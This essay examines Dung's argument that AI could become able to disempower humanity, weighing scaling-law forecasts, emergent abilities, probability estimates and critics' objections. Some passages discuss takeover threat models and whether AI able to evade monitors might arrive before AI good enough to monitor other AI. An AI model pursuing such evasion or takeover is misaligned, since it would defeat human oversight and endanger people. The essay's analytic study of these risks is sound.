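Scaling laws forecast a model's pretraining loss, but we have no formula for predicting which abilities, such as being able to take over a power grid, a model will have at a given loss. How much this weakens Dung's first premise depends on how strong a claim we need it to make. The uncertainty weakens the claim that AI will have such abilities by 2030 much more than the claim that AI could have them by 2100.

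### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) made this combination their central thesis in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argue that any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all tasks changes smoothly. In the GPT-3 family, for example, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The metric objection may explain some of this abruptness, but people still hadn't forecast the jump.

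They compare the situation to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. The comparison partly holds, since a forecaster can be sure that July will be warmer than January without knowing the temperature on July 14. But the forecaster can also use a century of July records to estimate how often a day gets dangerously hot. No comparable record exists for estimating how often a 0.1 drop in loss brings the ability to break into a power grid.

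A model can also have an ability well before anyone notices it, because nobody has given it the right input. Ganguli and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

Ganguli and colleagues think that the predictable average improvement in bigger models drives investment, while their unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what releasing them will do. Both points support other parts of Dung's argument. His second premise is that someone will build dangerous AI if they can, and one of his reasons is that some developers will underestimate the danger, partly because new abilities are often unpredictable. He also says that the more discontinuous progress is, the less likely it is that a weaker AI's failed attempt to disempower humanity will warn people in time. A critic who uses unpredictability against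 the first premise therefore makes the second harder to attack.

### What Pachocki's forecast rests on

Yudkowsky complained about OpenAI's loss curve that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where. This complaint predates the curve. In a 2021 forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant said that GPT-3 had gained completely unpredicted abilities that its perplexity on a standard test text didn't measure.

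Pachocki has since matched abilities to losses after the fact. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists them:

| Loss on OpenAI's code | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Usable step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| below 0.8 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
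| about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know which |

He adds that perhaps nobody is testing for the abilities in the last row.

The obvious support for that row is the track record in the other rows. Loss fell by 0.23 between the first row and the fourth, about three steps of the size Pachocki now forecasts, and each step brought something important. After three successes in three tries, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to turn a short record into a probability, gives a fourth success a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

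That 80% is very weak evidence. Pachocki chose the milestones after seeing the results, and with so many abilities improving at once, almost any stretch of the curve contains something that fits the label "transformative". The record also lacks a control, such as a comparison with steps where loss barely changed. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and an observer would have called that step transformative too.

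Mathematics is a better case because OpenAI was already testing its models on it. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report on Pachocki's post, the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a Slack thread. OpenAI therefore has a record of earlier models mostly failing, though better post-training may explain part of the change.

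To support the forecast properly, OpenAI could list 50 tasks that its present models fail, hold the post-training method and the budget for attempts constant, and predict how many of the tasks a model with a loss of 0.69 will complete. If a model with a loss of 0.73 completed three and a model with a loss of 0.69 completed 25, the loss would have been informative about their abilities.

The size of the next step is also unclear because the loss floor is unknown, which Pachocki counts among the weaknesses of his measure. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 64% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.65, but only 15% if it is 0.30. Past steps of 0.07 may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

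### Possible, soon, or in a certain order

People draw three different conclusions from falling loss, and unpredictable abilities affect them very differently:

| Conclusion | What it needs | Effect of unpredictable abilities |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to disempower humanity is possible by 2100 | All five assumptions, at whatever loss developers reach by then | Small, since nobody has to say where on the curve the ability appears |
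| Such AI will exist by 2030 | All five assumptions, the loss at which the abilities appear, and the speed at which loss falls | Large, since an error about the loss becomes an error about the date |
| Some abilities will arrive before others | The task and reach assumptions, and the position of each ability relative to the others | Largest, since small errors can reverse the order |

When loss falls faster, an error about the loss an ability needs has less effect on the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some dangerous ability needs a loss of 0.60 and it really needs 0.50. The mistake moves the date by less than eight months at the rate Cotra and Denain calculate for 2026, but by four and a half years at the earlier rate. If the floor is above 0.50, however, pretraining never reaches the required loss.

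Forecasts of which ability will appear first are less reliable. Suppose we expect AI good enough to monitor other AI to appear at a loss of 0.65, and AI good enough to evade the monitor at 0.62, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05. Even if both are certain to arrive, the probability that the monitor comes first is only about 66%. This makes Pachocki's proposed limits more sensible, because companies can agree to wait for good monitoring even if nobody can predict that it will come first.

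One shortcut for predicting what models can do is to rank tasks by how hard people find them. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, completed with Claude. According to 虎嗅网, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued from this that the hardest intellectual problems in almost every other field are easier than this one. He concluded that models are already clever enough to automate AI research and mainly lack know-how, infrastructure and experiments.

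But a benchmark called SWE-CoWork appeared in the same month, and KIberblick reports that the best coding agents fully completed only 8 of its 101 tasks, though they passed almost two thirds of the individual tests. Grading each task as all or nothing makes the result look worse than it is. Even so, anyone ranking tasks by human difficulty would have put ordinary programming jobs before the Riemann hypothesis, so AI evidently doesn't acquire abilities in the same order as people.

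### How uncertainty cuts both ways

Dung grants that predicting technology is very hard and often impossible. He says this should stop us from being certain that powerful AI will arrive in a given period, and also from being extremely confident that it won't arrive by 2100.

We can see what this means with invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster's median date is 2050, a wait of 24 years, and that they express their uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 3 means that they give about a two-thirds chance to a wait between 8 and 72 years. With a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities are:

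| Uncertainty about the wait | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | less than 0.001% | 99.7% |
| Factor of 3 | 5% | 85% |
| Factor of 10 | 22% | 69% |

Greater uncertainty makes arrival by 2030 more likely and arrival by 2100 less likely. So it is a mistake to cite the unpredictability of AI as a reason to relax about the next few years, and it is equally a mistake to cite it as a reason to believe Dung's premise. (The table also assumes that such AI arrives eventually. Dung concedes that something like an all-out nuclear war could end technological progress, and tells readers to lower their confidence accordingly.)

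The obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the 2050 median, which we can't derive from ignorance. With a median of 2200 and the same factor of 10, the probability of arrival by 2100 is 36%. Treating all possibilities as equally likely avoids choosing a median but requires choosing a scale. Suppose we know only that the required training compute is between 10^27 and 10^37 operations. The chance that 10^32 is enough is 50% if every order of magnitude is equally likely, but 0.001% if every number of operations is equally likely.

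Dung remarks that more time remains until 2100 than the field had existed when he wrote. This comparison has the same problem. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without success imply a 51% chance (74/145) of success in the next 74. Those 70 years are counted from 1956. If we instead start counting about 350 years ago, when Leibniz hoped to settle arguments by calculation, the rule gives 17%.

I think this objection succeeds against anyone who derives a probability from ignorance alone, but that Dung mostly doesn't do this. His point about uncertainty only rules out probabilities very close to 0 or 1. For a more definite estimate, he relies on the record of what AI has learned to do.

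### Dung's induction

According to Dung, nobody has identified an important capacity that doesn't improve with scale. Even on tasks where larger models did worse, performance mostly recovered in still larger models. He infers from this that further scaling will arguably bring AGI.

How researchers choose what to measure weakens this inference. They build benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so they choose tasks that some models can nearly do. A benchmark on which every model scores zero for years attracts little attention, and nobody has a good benchmark for holding a political alliance together for a decade. Researchers have picked capacities that are quick to test, which are also the easiest for developers to train models on. If they had instead drawn 60 capacities at random from a list of 100 and found that all 60 improved, we could be fairly confident about the other 40.

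Very small improvements with scale also fit Dung's generalization. Scores on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and nobody extrapolating from those scores would have expected human-level performance soon.

Even brisk improvement needn't reach a given level. Here are two invented curves, each step being a tenfold increase in compute:

| Tenfold increases in compute | Score if the ceiling is 70% | Score if the ceiling is 100% |
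|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 63% | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 75% |
| 4 | 68% | 81% |

If experts score 80%, AI overtakes them at the fourth step on one curve and never on the other. With ordinary noise in the scores, a researcher who had seen only the first three rows couldn't tell which curve the AI was following.

Dung replies that models have already come most of the way, so it would be a coincidence if progress stopped just before human level. But how far they have come depends on the scale. Suppose GPT-1 scores 25% on an exam, GPT-4 scores 85% and experts score 99%. The first gap is 60 points and the second is 14. But GPT-4 makes a fifth as many errors as GPT-1, while experts make a fifteenth as many as GPT-4, so measured by the ratio of errors, most of the distance remains. We can use benchmarks to rank models, but not to choose between these scales.

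Stopping near human level wouldn't have to be a coincidence either. Models learn from text that people wrote, so a critic could expect imitation to level off at about the writers' ability. I think this is the best rival to Dung's hypothesis, at least for the models he was writing about. It fits 2026 less well, because no person had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. Reinforcement learning doesn't have the same natural stopping point.

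Another rival view is that progress will continue, but not because of scale. The 2021 forum discussion contains a good example from the game of Go. Programs that relied on tree search alone had stopped improving, and in 2021 they still came nowhere near human champions. AlphaGo continued the earlier trend in the strength of Go programs because someone had found a new method.

ARC-AGI fits this rival explanation very well. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, though its base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4o. The wider record fits too. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

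This supports Dung's conclusion, since his premise allows any route to powerful AI, but it weakens his argument for that conclusion. If progress depends on new methods, smooth scaling laws are no reason to expect those methods on time.

### The sceptics and 2026

Dung's demand that critics name the missing capacity seems too strict to me. Even without knowing which capacity AI systems will lack, a critic can reasonably doubt that they will become able to disempower humanity.

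Still, when critics do name something, we can check their claim. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That is no longer credible for reliability and planning, since agents now complete half of the software tasks that take a person a work week, and the tasks they complete 80% of the time have also become much longer.

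Data efficiency is a much better choice. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. Waymo's driverless cars did later reach the freeways, but in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). More practice evidently made the cars good drivers, but that doesn't show that they can learn from less practice.

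The best-known critic is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and fail unpredictably on others. This is a serious objection to the disempowerment argument, because a takeover would be extremely unlike anything in the training data. The AI couldn't rehearse it, people would be trying to stop it, and one strange mistake partway through could make it fail. High scores on tasks that resemble training would be only weak evidence that an AI could succeed at a takeover.

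Marcus's concrete forecasts have held up less well than the worry behind them. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. That year he also offered to bet Elon Musk that AI in 2029 would manage at most two of five feats, including converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof comes with about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing such proofs, and the Lean community confirmed it within a day. This is only one proof, but after a formalization of that size it is hard to think of an ordinary proof that would be out of reach. His prediction looks safer for another of the feats, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, given results like the 8 out of 101.

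Marcus could also claim some credit. He has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, and a language model that writes Lean for a proof checker combines the two. That would make him right about what pure networks lack, but it wouldn't make powerful AI less likely, because developers can add the missing part.

Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. On this view, AI keeps improving without an explosion, so the argument doesn't depend on AI lacking any particular ability. Because it is about whether growth can last, it also makes no dated forecast that events in 2026 could refute.

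Recent evidence counts against an early slowdown. 虎嗅网 reports that, of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents completed 23% on their own in March and 46% in October. But research could speed up for a year or two even if Thorstad is right, because ideas can get harder to find while the number of researchers, human or AI, grows even faster. His argument applies mainly to the near dates, and slow, steady improvement until 2100 could still be enough for Dung's.

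### Putting numbers on the chain

If each of the five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.8^5, or about 33%. That estimate could be too high or too low.

The assumptions probably aren't independent. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where AI is easy and each assumption has a 95% chance of being true, or in one where AI is hard and each has a 65% chance. Each assumption still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is now (0.95^5 + 0.65^5)/2, or about 44%. If the assumptions were always either all true or all false, it would be 80%.

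The dependence can also go the other way. If loss on code falls fast because developers put more code into the training text, the trend assumption does well at the expense of the task assumption. And in a world where several companies can build extremely capable AI, people may have more capable defenders, which makes the sufficiency assumption less likely. Knowing only that each assumption has an 80% chance, we can't exclude any value between 0 and 80%. (This problem goes away if the reader estimates each assumption on the condition that the earlier ones hold. The product is then right, but the estimates are harder to make.)

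AI systems can also become more capable without lower loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then most likely build even smarter ones, whatever happened to the loss. Ivanov found that open models kept gaining ability at a fixed loss, which is a modest version of this already happening.

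Such routes replace only the first three assumptions in the example. Trend, task and reach have a 51% chance of all holding. Suppose that if they don't, there is a 40% chance that AI gets the necessary abilities in some other way. The chance of the abilities rises to 71%. The AI must still be able to pursue goals and prevail over human resistance, so we multiply by 0.8 twice and get 45%. Even if AI were certain to get the abilities, the overall chance would be only 64%. Having many ways to get superior ability doesn't make it more likely that superior ability is enough to defeat humanity.

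These other routes make dates harder to forecast. Larsen and colleagues point out that if companies agreed to cap loss, they would still have an incentive to look for better pretraining methods, and would accumulate some that they weren't allowed to use. If the cap were relaxed or a company broke it, much of that progress could arrive at once, and a forecaster extrapolating from the capped years would badly underestimate it.

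### Evidence that doesn't go through loss

If abilities can't be predicted from loss, scaling laws no longer give a reason to expect AI to become capable of disempowering humanity. Tests of what AI can do could still support that conclusion, because they don't depend on any relationship between loss and ability.

Suppose a reader gives the reach assumption a 50% chance and thinks a result like the Riemann proof was three times as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false. The result should raise their estimate to 75%. If they later learn that loss is a poor guide to ability, their estimate should stay at 75%, because they didn't use the loss to reach it.

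If AI already has an ability, direct evidence of it makes the trend and task assumptions unnecessary. Direct evidence also shortens the extrapolation needed for reach, since it is easier to believe that agents will get from a week's work to a year's than that a text predictor will get there from nothing. But it can also count against the premise. For example, agents still fail some office tasks.

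But it can't establish the premise by itself, because the only direct test of whether an AI could disempower humanity is an attempt. Researchers can test the abilities involved, such as hacking, persuasion and carrying out long projects, and stage small-scale contests between AI attackers and defenders. Somebody then has to judge whether the results show that an AI could succeed at the whole task.
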